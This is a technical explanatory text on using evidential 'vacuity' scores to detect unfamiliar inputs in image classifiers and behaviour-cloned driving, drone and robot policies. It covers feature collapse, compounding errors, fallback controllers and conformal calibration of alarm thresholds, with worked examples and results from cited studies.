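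Collapse happens because training rewards a classifier only for keeping information that helps separate its classes. If no cat, dog or horse in the training data has stripes, a stripe detector would not reduce the loss. As a result, according to *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023), the network consistently misses anomalies that consist of new features it does not capture well.

Forcing the features of each class closer together can make detection worse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* tested the CenterLoss penalty, which does this during training, on CIFAR-10. The penalty improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC across house numbers, new object classes and random noise from 0.948 to 0.937. This shows that better classification does not guarantee better detection, although the effect is small and the detector measured distances between features instead of vacuity.

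The features can also contain information that the last layer discards. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose in *COSTARR* that the small weights learned in training help separate the known classes but discard information that would identify unknown ones. In their experiments, detection improved when they used the features both before and after multiplication by these weights.

To distinguish these two problems, a practitioner can take a sample of unfamiliar inputs that got low vacuity and measure how far each one's features are from those of the nearest training example. The same measurement on held-out familiar inputs provides a baseline. If the distances are similar, the features have collapsed and the network needs different ones. If the unfamiliar inputs are clearly farther away, the last layer is discarding the difference, and a detector that uses the features directly could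 recover it.

### Shared features

Even when the features distinguish a new object from the known classes, the network can assign it plenty of evidence if it is made of known parts. The deer lacks one horse feature, and its vacuity is only 0.33, compared with 0.23 for a real horse. The fox has some cat features and some dog features, and the evidence for the two classes adds up, so its vacuity is 0.20, lower than the real horse's.

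Dissonance can reveal cases like the fox. The model assigns beliefs of 0.4 each to "cat" and "dog", so the fox's dissonance is 0.80, while the horse's is 0. But the deer's dissonance is also 0, because all its evidence is for one class.

In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) call confident mistakes about new classes that closely resemble known ones the "familiarity trap". They trained classifiers on hundreds of bird species and sorted unseen species by taxonomic distance from the known birds. The closest group contained new species from the same genus as a known bird, and the most distant included organisms that were not animals. Scores based on raw outputs or softmax probabilities still worked best on the closest species, ahead of those based on disagreement between networks or on distances between features. Shared features are therefore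 a problem for other kinds of detector too.

The familiar patterns an image retains can affect OOD detection as much as its subject does. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) compared shrinking larger OOD photographs to fit a CIFAR-10 classifier with cropping them, and found the shrunken ones harder to detect. The paper's explanation is that cropping breaks up the overall structure, which leaves fewer familiar features.

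Even noise can trigger a learned feature. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict age from face photographs. When they blurred the photographs, the network's internal signals became weaker, as their account predicts. When they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, the signals became stronger and the predicted ages rose. They suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. High vacuity on one kind of corrupted image therefore does not guarantee high vacuity on another.

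Carlotti and colleagues trained networks to tell galaxies from quasars by their spectra and used stars as the OOD class. The standard evidential network had an AUROC of 0.49, and they point out that stars share low-level spectral features with the two known classes. But the network's accuracy on galaxies and quasars was only 50%, so it had not learned the original task, which makes it harder to attribute the low AUROC to shared features. An ensemble with 89% accuracy reached an AUROC of 0.74, which suggests that stars are hard to detect even for a well-trained classifier.

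The most direct way to look for shared features is to test on new classes that vary in their similarity to the training classes. Without such data, a practitioner can leave one known class out of training and treat it as unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs with the lowest vacuity are the most informative. If most of them receive the same predicted class and resemble it, shared features are the likely cause. Blurring the object, as Dietterich and Guyer did, shows where the evidence came from. If vacuity stays low after blurring, the evidence probably came from the background or the object's outline.

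Low vacuity on an input that resembles the training data is not always a fault. McNamara trained a language model to answer one set of multiple-choice science questions and tested whether vacuity could detect questions from other sets. When all the questions had the same number of answer options, vacuity's AUROC was about 0.9 on mathematics questions but only 0.49 to 0.55 on another set of science questions. Flagging the new science questions would be unnecessary if the model can answer them, but vacuity gives almost no warning if the model cannot.

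## Using vacuity on a behaviour-cloned policy

A cloned policy with a few possible actions is a classifier, so an engineer can give it an evidential head and compute vacuity exactly as for images. Unlike an image classifier's outputs, however, the policy's outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a driving policy that steers slightly wrong receives a different view of the road a moment later.

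### Small errors that compound

*Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the simplest way to train a clone, which is to treat the recorded state-action pairs (s, a) as independent samples and minimise the sum of −log G(a | s). Here G(a | s) is the probability the network gives to action a in state s, so the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with states as inputs and demonstrated actions as labels.

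The samples are not independent, because each state follows from the previous action. Suppose a clone chooses wrongly in 0.1% of familiar states, and that after its first mistake it reaches only unfamiliar states, where it always chooses wrongly. Over 100 steps it makes 4.9 wrong choices on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no consequences. Over 200 steps it makes 18.8, so doubling the run's length roughly quadruples the wrong choices. This is the worst case of compounding error. Real clones often recover from a mistake, but accuracy measured on recorded states doesn't show how often.

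*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) describes a drone policy that closely matched an expert planner on recorded flights but failed when it flew. Lee trained it on about 5.5 million frames from the planner in simulated forests. On held-out expert frames, the median error of its velocity command was 0.02 m/s, and its classifier, which picks one of six manoeuvres such as cruising, dodging sideways or braking to a hover, agreed with the expert 98% of the time. Yet the policy completed none of its 60 test missions. On states that a later version of the policy had reached in flight, the classifier agreed with the expert only 57% of the time, the median velocity error was 0.50 m/s, and 22% of the commands pointed more than 45 degrees away from the expert's.

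The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The clone runs, an expert labels each state the clone reaches with the correct action, and the engineer adds these pairs to the training data and retrains. One round of DAgger raised Lee's success rate to 21% over 180 missions, but later rounds did not improve it further.

Vacuity might reveal compounding errors early enough for something else to intervene, though it does not prevent them. However, a clone usually drifts away from the demonstrations in small steps, so the first unfamiliar states it reaches are near-OOD inputs, which are the hardest to detect. Vacuity may become clearly high only when the car is already leaving the road.

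### Fitting the head and logging vacuity

For a driving clone, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose a small set of actions. Steering angles are continuous, so they have to go into bins, and very fine bins cause trouble. If one driver steers 5 degrees and another 6 degrees in the same bend, fine bins turn this into a disagreement between labels.
2. Hold out whole drives instead of random frames. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a random held-out frame would have near copies in the training data and a misleadingly low vacuity.
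3. Replace the softmax layer with an evidential head. The software library *probly* (2026) sets α = exp(o) + 1 and trains with the squared-error loss and the KL penalty. It raises the penalty weight to 1.0 over 100 epochs for CIFAR-10, but only to 0.01, over 5 epochs, for the thousand classes of ImageNet.
4. Check for collapsed evidence, as in the section on training, using a softmax clone trained on the same data for comparison.
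5. At each step, take the action with the largest α_k, and log the evidence for every action along with the vacuity and the dissonance.
6. Run the clone in a simulator or under supervision, and compare its vacuity log with the logs from the held-out drives.

Choosing the action with the largest α_k matches the convention that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives for DAgger, which is to use the most likely action when there are only a few to choose from.

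A penalty weight below 1.0 is a safer starting point for a policy with four or five actions, although having fewer classes than CIFAR-10 might suggest 1.0. Demonstrators disagree about actions far more often than people disagree about CIFAR-10 image labels, and disagreement combined with a strong penalty raises vacuity.

Rare actions need a separate check. Emergency braking might account for one recorded frame in a thousand, and the network may never learn to produce much evidence for it. Vacuity would then be high in the states where the demonstrators braked hard, even though the data include those states. Averaging vacuity separately for each demonstrated action on the held-out drives reveals this problem. If it appears, collecting more braking examples or repeating the existing ones is better than raising the alarm threshold.

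### A driving example

Suppose a cloned driving policy has four actions (steer left, steer right, go straight and brake) and meets three states. On an empty road, every demonstrator went straight. With a fallen branch in the middle of the lane, half of them steered left around it and half steered right. No demonstrator met a flooded road. The evidence values are invented.

| State | Evidence (left, right, straight, brake) | Expected probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
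|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0, 0, 36, 0 | 0.025, 0.025, 0.925, 0.025 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Fallen branch | 18, 18, 0, 0 | 0.475, 0.475, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Flooded road | 0.5, 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.17, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

At both the branch and the flood, none of the clone's actions is clearly the most probable, but the two cases need different responses. The car can pass the branch on either side as long as it keeps to one. But tiny changes in the image can make the top action alternate between left and right until the car hits the branch. A program can prevent this by holding the chosen action for a second or so when dissonance is high and vacuity is low. At the flood, the clone's top action, with a probability of 0.33, is to drive straight into the water, and there is no reason to trust it.

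This separation depends on the training loss. The branch is the evenly split case calculated earlier, for which the 2018 loss at full weight favours a vacuity of 0.89. That is higher than the vacuity at the flood, and the dissonance is only 0.11, so neither number shows that the branch is familiar but disputed.

An engineer can still tell the two cases apart by looking up training states similar to the flagged one. If there are many and their actions differ, the flag came from disagreement, but if there are hardly any, the state was new.

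### Slowing down, handing over and asking

A flag, meaning a vacuity above the chosen threshold, is useful only if it triggers a response. The mildest response is to slow down, which gives the machine more time and makes any mistake less harmful.

Lee's drone slows in stages as its uncertainty score rises. The score is the disagreement among five small networks that each predict the camera features a tenth of a second ahead, but the same scheme would work with vacuity. Below a lower limit, the drone flies at the commanded speed. Between the lower and upper limits, a multiplier gradually reduces the speed, to no less than half the commanded speed. Above the upper limit, the drone brakes and hovers. With vacuity limits of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, a vacuity of 0.4 would give a multiplier of 0.75. The turning rate stays as commanded, so the drone can keep looking around, and a better view may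 lower the score.

Lee also smooths the score so that it rises at once but falls slowly. For vacuity, the smoothed value would be

ū_t = max(u_t, 0.9 ū_{t−1} + 0.1 u_t).

If vacuity jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 for a single step, the smoothed value goes to 0.5 and then declines through 0.46 and 0.42. Without smoothing, a score that hovers around a limit would make the machine brake and accelerate many times a second.

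Lee has not yet run most of the planned ablations, which would isolate the effect of parts such as this one. The largest measured gain came from a safety shield that uses no uncertainty estimate. It stores the camera's depth readings for 15 seconds and overrides commands that would take the drone too close to an obstacle. It raised the best policy's success rate from 21% to 52% and cut crashes from 72% of missions to 22%, but timeouts rose from 3% to 23%. When a sensor can measure the danger directly, as a depth camera can with trees, that measurement is a better basis for braking than unfamiliarity.

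The machine can also hand control to a person or an expert program. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) let the clone act during training only when the variance of the actions proposed by an ensemble of clones was below a threshold and their mean was within a set distance of the expert's action. After training there is no expert action to compare with, so only the variance test remains, and vacuity could replace the ensemble's variance in that test.

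Menda and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that experts avoid danger, so unfamiliar states tend to be closer to failure. That is reasonable for a driver who keeps clear of walls, but less so on a narrow mountain road that the demonstrators drove every day, where the danger is familiar, or in an empty car park they never visited, where the unfamiliar state is harmless. Handing over to a person takes time, so the machine should usually slow down first.

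Another option is to ask for more demonstrations, during or after the run. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts from a cloned policy and requests the expert's action only at selected steps of each run. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (2026), Keller, Bloße and colleagues used unfamiliarity to choose which demonstrations to request for a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions. After 75 of these requests, the policy succeeded in 66% of attempts at ten household tasks, compared with 55% after 75 random requests.

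Their score compares the policy's internal features for a state with stored features from the demonstrations. It is close to 0 at a stored example and close to 1 far from all of them, so a new demonstration lowers the score for similar states as soon as it is stored. All 75 requests therefore brought in new demonstrations, while random selection brought in only 46 on average because it often picked ones the policy already had. Vacuity, by contrast, changes only when the network is retrained, and nothing guarantees that it falls by the right amount.

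### Falling back on another controller

A machine can also switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the demonstrations. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) mixes a cloned driving planner with one built on traffic rules, in proportions set by the amount of evidence.

Both planners score the same set of candidate paths for the next three seconds. The rule-based planner distributes a fixed budget of imaginary observations, N_prior, among the paths according to how well each follows rules such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The cloned planner adds its evidence, and the car takes the path with the highest total. Suppose the budget is 100, and the rules give 90 to staying in lane and 10 to overtaking:

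| | Evidence from the clone (stay, overtake) | Total (stay, overtake) | Weight of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 100, 900 | 190, 910 | 0.09 |
| Unfamiliar scene | 5, 45 | 95, 55 | 0.67 |

The clone favours overtaking by nine to one in both scenes, but overtaking is the final choice only in the familiar one. The last column is N_prior / (total evidence + N_prior), the general formula for vacuity in subjective logic, with N_prior as the prior weight W and the rules' preferences as the base rates. RuleFuser therefore uses vacuity to weight the rules against the clone, without setting a threshold for unfamiliar scenes.

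Patrikar and colleagues depart from the standard method by computing the evidence with a normalizing flow, a network that models the probability density of the training data's features. Unlike the output of an ordinary evidential head, a density must integrate to 1, so raising it in one region lowers it elsewhere.

Patrikar and colleagues trained the system on recorded drives from Boston or Singapore and tested it in both cities, which differ in traffic density and in the side of the road on which people drive. The safety score combines collisions and leaving the road, and lower is better:

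| Trained in | Tested in | Clone alone | Rules alone | RuleFuser | Average total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 10.4 million |
| Boston | Singapore | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 3.5 million |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.07 million |
| Singapore | Boston | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 million |

In the unfamiliar city, RuleFuser's score was 38% better than the clone's, averaged over the two directions. In Singapore, most of the gain came from the rules, which did almost as well alone. The Boston result supports mixing more strongly, because RuleFuser clearly beat both planners, which were equally poor there. RuleFuser also achieved a better trade-off between safety and similarity to human driving than a version that mixed the planners in fixed proportions, so the evidence carried useful information.

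The evidence fell by two thirds when the system trained in Boston moved to Singapore, but only by a fifth when the Singapore system moved to Boston. Patrikar and colleagues point out that many scenes in a new city are still fairly familiar, since following a lane is much the same everywhere. Even with a hundred candidate paths, the standard vacuity formula K / S would give the Boston system about 0.00001 in Boston and 0.00003 in Singapore, so the absolute value would be nearly useless here.

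On familiar Boston streets, RuleFuser's paths were on average 71% farther from the human driver's than the clone's were. Its rule-based fallback planner also collided more often than the clone in Boston, because it assumed that other vehicles keep a constant speed and so failed to move out of the way of cars behind it. A fallback therefore needs its own testing before a system switches to it when a flag is raised. The tests also compared planned paths with recorded traffic, without letting the planner drive, so they do not show whether RuleFuser limits compounding error, which Patrikar and colleagues leave to future work.

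*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tests a fallback on moving robots. The robots learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. A second network, the safety critic, evaluates each action before the robot takes it. It estimates the risk that the action will lead to a safety violation, such as toppling a stack of blocks or pressing too hard, and how uncertain that estimate is. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over and steers the robot back to safety.

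The critic uses evidential regression, a relative of evidential classification for predicting quantities instead of classes. It outputs the parameters of a distribution over the mean and variance of a number, and the uncertainty is the variance of that mean. There are no classes, so K / S does not exist. The table compares recovery triggered by risk alone with recovery triggered by risk or uncertainty, counting unsafe events over the whole of training:

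| Task | Risk alone: success, unsafe events | Risk or uncertainty: success, unsafe events |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the middle block of a stack (simulated) | 77%, 234 | 81%, 154 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 63%, 360 | 67%, 310 |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 66%, 32 | 83%, 15 |

Across the three tasks, using both signals reduced unsafe events by 23.5% compared with risk alone and by 31.1% compared with uncertainty alone. These percentages imply about 695 unsafe events with uncertainty alone, compared with 626 with risk alone. Adding a familiarity signal to the risk estimate therefore improved safety, but using it in place of the risk estimate led to more unsafe events.

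A behaviour-cloned policy normally has no risk estimate. Shithil and Liu trained their critic on examples of failure and set its thresholds with 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Demonstrations usually contain only successes, so an engineer who wants to combine vacuity with a risk estimate has to record some failures, perhaps in simulation.

Their uncertainty also fell as the critic's training data from one region of failures grew from 10% to 50% to 100% of 200 recorded runs. Evidential classifiers did not show this decrease when Shen and colleagues varied the amount of data, so the success of evidential regression here is only weak evidence that vacuity would work.

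### Overconfidence near the demonstrated path

Evidential regression has also been overconfident in the situation that matters most for a clone, when the robot has strayed from the demonstrated path. In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to climb stairs by imitating demonstrations on 21 staircases. From a laser scan, the network predicts the next five points on the path, half a metre apart, each with an ellipse that should contain the right point 90% of the time. After training and calibration on the original demonstrations alone, the ellipses contained the right point only 49% to 73% of the time when robots climbed unfamiliar stairs on their own.

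Dong and colleagues reduced the problem by adding artificial examples. They combined neighbouring laser scans into a three-dimensional map, computed what the robot would have measured if it had been up to 20 cm to the side or turned by up to 30 degrees, and labelled each example with points that lead back to the path. With these examples in both training and calibration, the ellipses contained the right point 84% to 92% of the time. On four unfamiliar staircases, 34 floors in total, a person had to intervene once instead of eight times.

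The controller did not use the ellipses in the test that counted interventions, so the improvement came from better predictions, not from a better response to uncertainty. Dong and colleagues also built a planner that relies less on uncertain points, but they compared its paths with other planners' only by example. When vacuity is used on a clone, artificial examples close to the demonstrated path can train the clone to recover from small errors. Vacuity is then needed only for larger departures, which are easier to detect.

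The variance of an ensemble can also stay too low to be a useful warning. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) studies a method that rewards a policy for staying in states where an ensemble of clones agrees. The method sets its threshold at a high quantile of the ensemble's variance on expert data. For one type of policy, the variance often stayed below this threshold, so nearly every step earned the reward. Vacuity that never crosses a threshold set on demonstrations is equally ambiguous, because the clone may have stayed in familiar states or vacuity may have failed to rise in unfamiliar ones. To find out which, one can put the clone in a few deliberately strange states and check whether vacuity rises.

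### Unfamiliarity and failure

A flag means that the network found little in the state that it had learned to treat as evidence, ideally because the demonstrations included few similar states. The chosen action may still be right. For example, a driving policy cloned from demonstrations without snow may correctly go straight on a straight, snowy road.

Keller and colleagues measured how much unfamiliarity and failure can differ. They compared their feature-based score with the disagreement between two separately trained policies. At the start of the experiment, the training data covered three of the ten household tasks. The policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed at the other seven. Both kinds of score ranked the tasks well, and their rank correlations with success averaged about 0.75 over two stages of training. But counting the demonstrations for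 each task gave 0.82, so the scores had mostly detected which tasks the data covered.

Within a task, the scores were much less informative. After the policy had received some demonstrations of every task, the best score predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 which starting positions would lead to failure, and the two-policy disagreement reached 0.55. This is partly due to chance, since about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no score computed from that position could predict.

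The scores predicted failures within a task better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.79, when Keller and colleagues deliberately altered the inputs, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out a camera. Even then, mild camera noise raised the unfamiliarity of the wrist camera's view without any observed loss of success. Of the changes that one score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made the policy fail completely.

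Whether a handover helps also depends on what takes over. Keller and colleagues passed the least familiar cases to a second policy trained on altered inputs. With the wrist camera blacked out, the second policy succeeded in 50% of attempts and the first in none. With the target object partly hidden, the second policy did 9 points worse than the first, so handing over would have hurt performance.

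Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, found a similar mismatch between uncertainty and error in road traffic. Their network predicts several possible paths for each road user and computes vacuity, K / S, over those paths. It then multiplies vacuity by the average uncertainty about positions along the paths, so the results don't isolate vacuity's contribution. In the examples they examined, the combined score was highest in complex scenes, such as a pedestrian close to a vehicle. The prediction errors were largest for fast vehicles driving almost straight, because small deviations add up over a long distance.

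The score was still useful for choosing training data. Marvi and colleagues trained on half of a driving dataset and then added another quarter. Choosing the added scenes by highest uncertainty gave a final-position error of 1.73, compared with 1.84 for choosing them at random. They did not test the score on data from a different source, so the experiment does not show that it can find unfamiliar scenes.

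### Failures that raise no flag

Some failures leave vacuity low even if the head works perfectly, most clearly when the demonstrator had information that the clone lacks. Suppose drivers on a straight road brake whenever they hear a siren, and the clone has a camera but no microphone. In states that look identical to the clone, the drivers went straight 70% of the time and braked 30%. Under the losses covered by Shen and colleagues' formula, with λ = 0.01, the best output is 70 units of evidence for going straight and 30 for braking. The vacuity is 4/104, or 0.04, and the clone goes straight every time, even when there is a siren.

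More demonstrations would not help, because they would contain the same mixture. We can tell from the dissonance of 0.58 that the drivers acted differently, but not why. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a driving example to show that cloning can perform worse than the demonstrator when hidden factors influence the recorded actions.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) calls this difference in information the imitation gap. It gives the example of a fruit-picking robot trained on human demonstrations. The robot lacks some of the pickers' information, so it would have to explore, but the demonstrations never show anyone exploring. The best way to find such gaps is to list what the demonstrators could see, hear and remember, and compare it with the clone's inputs.

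A clone can also receive the information without using it. Lee's drone policy took its own previous command as one of its inputs. In the expert's smooth flights, the next command is almost always nearly the same as the previous one, so the policy learned to repeat it. Replacing the camera image with one from another flight changed the velocity command by only 0.01 m/s, while replacing the previous command changed it by 0.85 m/s.

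Vacuity would probably be insensitive to the surroundings in such a policy. It is computed from the raw outputs, and if these hardly respond to the image, a completely new scene will hardly change them. Lee's swap test is a good check for any clone. The engineer replaces one input at a time with its value from another drive and records how much the evidence changes. If replacing the camera image changes nothing, low vacuity does not indicate that the road ahead is familiar.

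Removing the previous command from the inputs did not solve Lee's problem, because the policy then copied the measured velocity instead.

Finally, a large input can hide a fault in a small one. Keller and colleagues shifted the reported position of the robot's gripper by 3 cm. A score computed from 2,880 image and instruction features plus eight numbers describing the robot's state detected this change no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). A separate score for the eight numbers alone detected it perfectly. An evidential head that receives thousands of image features and a handful of sensor readings could have the same weakness, so each sensor needs its own check.

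### The missing direct test

There appears to be no published test of K / S as a familiarity signal on a cloned policy with discrete actions. Each trial above differs from that case in at least one important way, such as a different source of evidence, a regression output or a score that is not evidential.

*Online Adaptation for Enhancing Imitation Learning Policies* (2024) comes close because it places a Dirichlet distribution over a clone's discrete actions. But it sets each parameter to the clone's probability for that action, so the parameters always sum to 1 and the vacuity, K / S, equals K in every state. The method then adds counts of expert actions retrieved from similar recorded states, but to improve the choice of action, not to detect unfamiliar states. *EVORA* (2023) predicts a Dirichlet distribution for off-road robots, but over levels of ground traction instead of actions.

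A direct test would not be difficult to run in a driving simulator. The clone would drive new routes while an expert program recorded the action it would have taken in each state. Each state would need three labels: whether similar states occur in the demonstrations, whether the clone's action matched the expert's, and whether a crash followed within a few seconds. Vacuity could have a high AUROC for the first label and a low one for the other two, and a single combined score would hide the difference. Running a softmax clone on the same routes would show whether vacuity adds any information beyond the top action probability, which requires no extra computation.

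## Setting an alarm threshold and testing the detector

A vacuity alarm needs a threshold above which the system treats an input as unfamiliar. An engineer can choose the threshold using only familiar data, but needs out-of-distribution data to test whether the alarm works. Mistakes in that test can make a weak detector look excellent.

### Choosing the threshold from held-out data

The procedure has four steps:

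1. Hold out familiar data that played no part in training or in choosing settings such as λ. For a driving clone, hold out whole drives. These are the calibration data.
2. Compute the vacuity of every calibration input.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold at the matching quantile. For a rate of 1%, this is the value that 1% of the calibration inputs exceed.
4. Test the alarm on fresh familiar data to check the false-alarm rate, and on several OOD sets, from near to far, to see how many inputs it flags in each.

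A fixed cut-off such as u = 0.5 doesn't suit every model, because typical vacuity depends on λ, the evidence function and the number of classes. In Chen and colleagues' standard ten-class network, the average evidence for OOD images corresponds to a vacuity of 0.26, so a cut-off of 0.5 would miss a typical OOD image. With a hundred classes and λ = 0.01, Shen and colleagues' formula gives familiar images a vacuity of 0.50, so the same cut-off could flag about half of them. Retraining can also shift the values, so the engineer has to set the threshold again each time.

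Hayta and colleagues also choose a separate threshold for each model, but they start from a target accuracy. The system withholds every prediction whose uncertainty is above the threshold, and the rest must be 99.0%, 99.5% or 99.9% accurate. Suppose it withholds 200 of 1,000 predictions and 792 of the other 800 are right. Its accuracy on those 800 is 99%, but it answers only 80% of the inputs. This approach requires labelled data and limits wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. It works only if vacuity is related to error. Pandey and Yu found such a relationship, as their models became more accurate on the remaining test images when they lowered the vacuity threshold.

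### False alarms over a long run

A policy makes a decision at every step, so false alarms add up over a run. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a run of 500 independent steps in familiar states produces 500 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a rate of about 0.01% per step, and setting such a threshold takes nearly 10,000 independent calibration steps.

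Consecutive frames look alike, so real steps are not independent and false alarms come in clusters. If the 500 steps consisted of 50 blocks of ten identical frames, the average would still be five false alarms, but the chance of at least one would fall to 39%. The engineer therefore can't predict from the per-step rate alone how many runs an alarm will interrupt.

### How many alarms are right

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and the detector flags 90% of them and 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

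| Share of inputs that are OOD | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |

All four rows assume that the alarm catches 90% of OOD inputs. The last row resembles a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs, where the alarm looks far more trustworthy than it would on a road where unfamiliar scenes are rare. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs. Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Slowing down for a second is a minor disruption, but a person who has to take over will soon stop trusting an alarm that is usually wrong.

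### What a conformal threshold guarantees

The top 1% of the calibration data is only an estimate of the top 1% of all familiar inputs. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods based on ranks, turns this estimate into a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to outlier detection. For a new input, one counts the calibration inputs whose vacuity is at least as high and computes

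p = (1 + count) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration inputs. The system raises an alarm if p is no larger than the chosen false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration inputs and a rate of 1%, this happens when at most nine of them have a vacuity as high as the new input's. The threshold is therefore the tenth-largest calibration value.

If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. This holds for any network and any score. It requires at least 99 calibration inputs, because with fewer, p can never be as low as 0.01 and the alarm never sounds.

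The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the true false-alarm rate for any one set can be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues describe this variation with a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of calibration inputs and the threshold is the ℓ-th largest calibration value. If the threshold is the tenth-largest of 999 values, the rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and about one calibration set in ten gives a rate above 1.4%. Even with 1,600 calibration inputs, the rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

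Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this formula on photographs of house numbers. They divided about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The actual rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the formula predicts.

A higher threshold reduces the risk that an unrepresentative calibration set leads to a false-alarm rate above the target. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for finding a threshold that keeps the rate below a target with a chosen probability. In the example with 999 inputs, using the sixth-largest value instead of the tenth keeps the rate below 1% for at least 90% of calibration sets. The average rate is then 0.6%, but the alarm misses more OOD inputs. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution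 Detection* (2022) proves a similar guarantee for calibration sets above a minimum size.

None of these guarantees covers how many OOD inputs the alarm will catch. A detector that scored every input at random would also have a 1% false-alarm rate, but it would catch only 1% of OOD inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms often reduces the power to detect real outliers.

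The guarantee also covers familiar inputs as a whole, not each kind separately. If emergency braking makes up 0.1% of familiar frames, the alarm could sound on every one of them and use only a tenth of its 1% allowance. The engineer should therefore also measure the false-alarm rate for each action.

### Reviewing a batch of alarms

Someone who reviews a day's recordings may care more about the share of flagged inputs that turn out to be familiar. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate, which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit. For m inputs and a limit q, the procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k × q / m, and flags the inputs with the k lowest p-values. With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 20%, it flags at least ten inputs if the tenth-lowest p-value is no higher than 0.002.

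*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If the vacuities in that set happen to be low, every new input looks less familiar than it should. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average despite this dependence.

Fisher's method combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, but it can exceed its intended false-alarm rate. With a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

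### A threshold for whole runs

For a policy, the engineer can calibrate on whole runs instead of individual steps. Each state in a robot's run depends on the earlier ones, so Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy calibrate this way in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). They reduce each calibration run to one number, a high quantile of its uncertainty over time, and apply the conformal rule to those numbers.

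Suppose an engineer has 99 held-out drives and records the highest vacuity in each. If the threshold is set to the fifth-largest of these 99 values, at most 5% of new drives should ever cross it, however similar consecutive frames are. Using each drive's 99th percentile instead of its maximum makes the threshold less sensitive to single odd frames. The guarantee is then that at most 5% of new drives will spend more than 1% of their steps above the threshold.

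Seo and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on its threshold, although they measured uncertainty by ensemble disagreement rather than vacuity. In a simulated driving task, their safety monitor correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones at the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%.

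The guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. Calibrating on the demonstrators' drives breaks this assumption for a cloned policy, because the clone drives a little differently from them even when nothing goes wrong. Supervised drives in which the clone performed well are better calibration data.

### Testing from near to far

For a driving policy cloned from dry daytime drives in one city, the OOD test sets might be the same streets at dusk, a second city, heavy snow and a faulty camera. The engineer needs to report a result for each set, because an average can hide a complete failure on the set closest to the training data. If the engineer uses OOD data to choose λ or the evidence function, the final test needs different OOD data.

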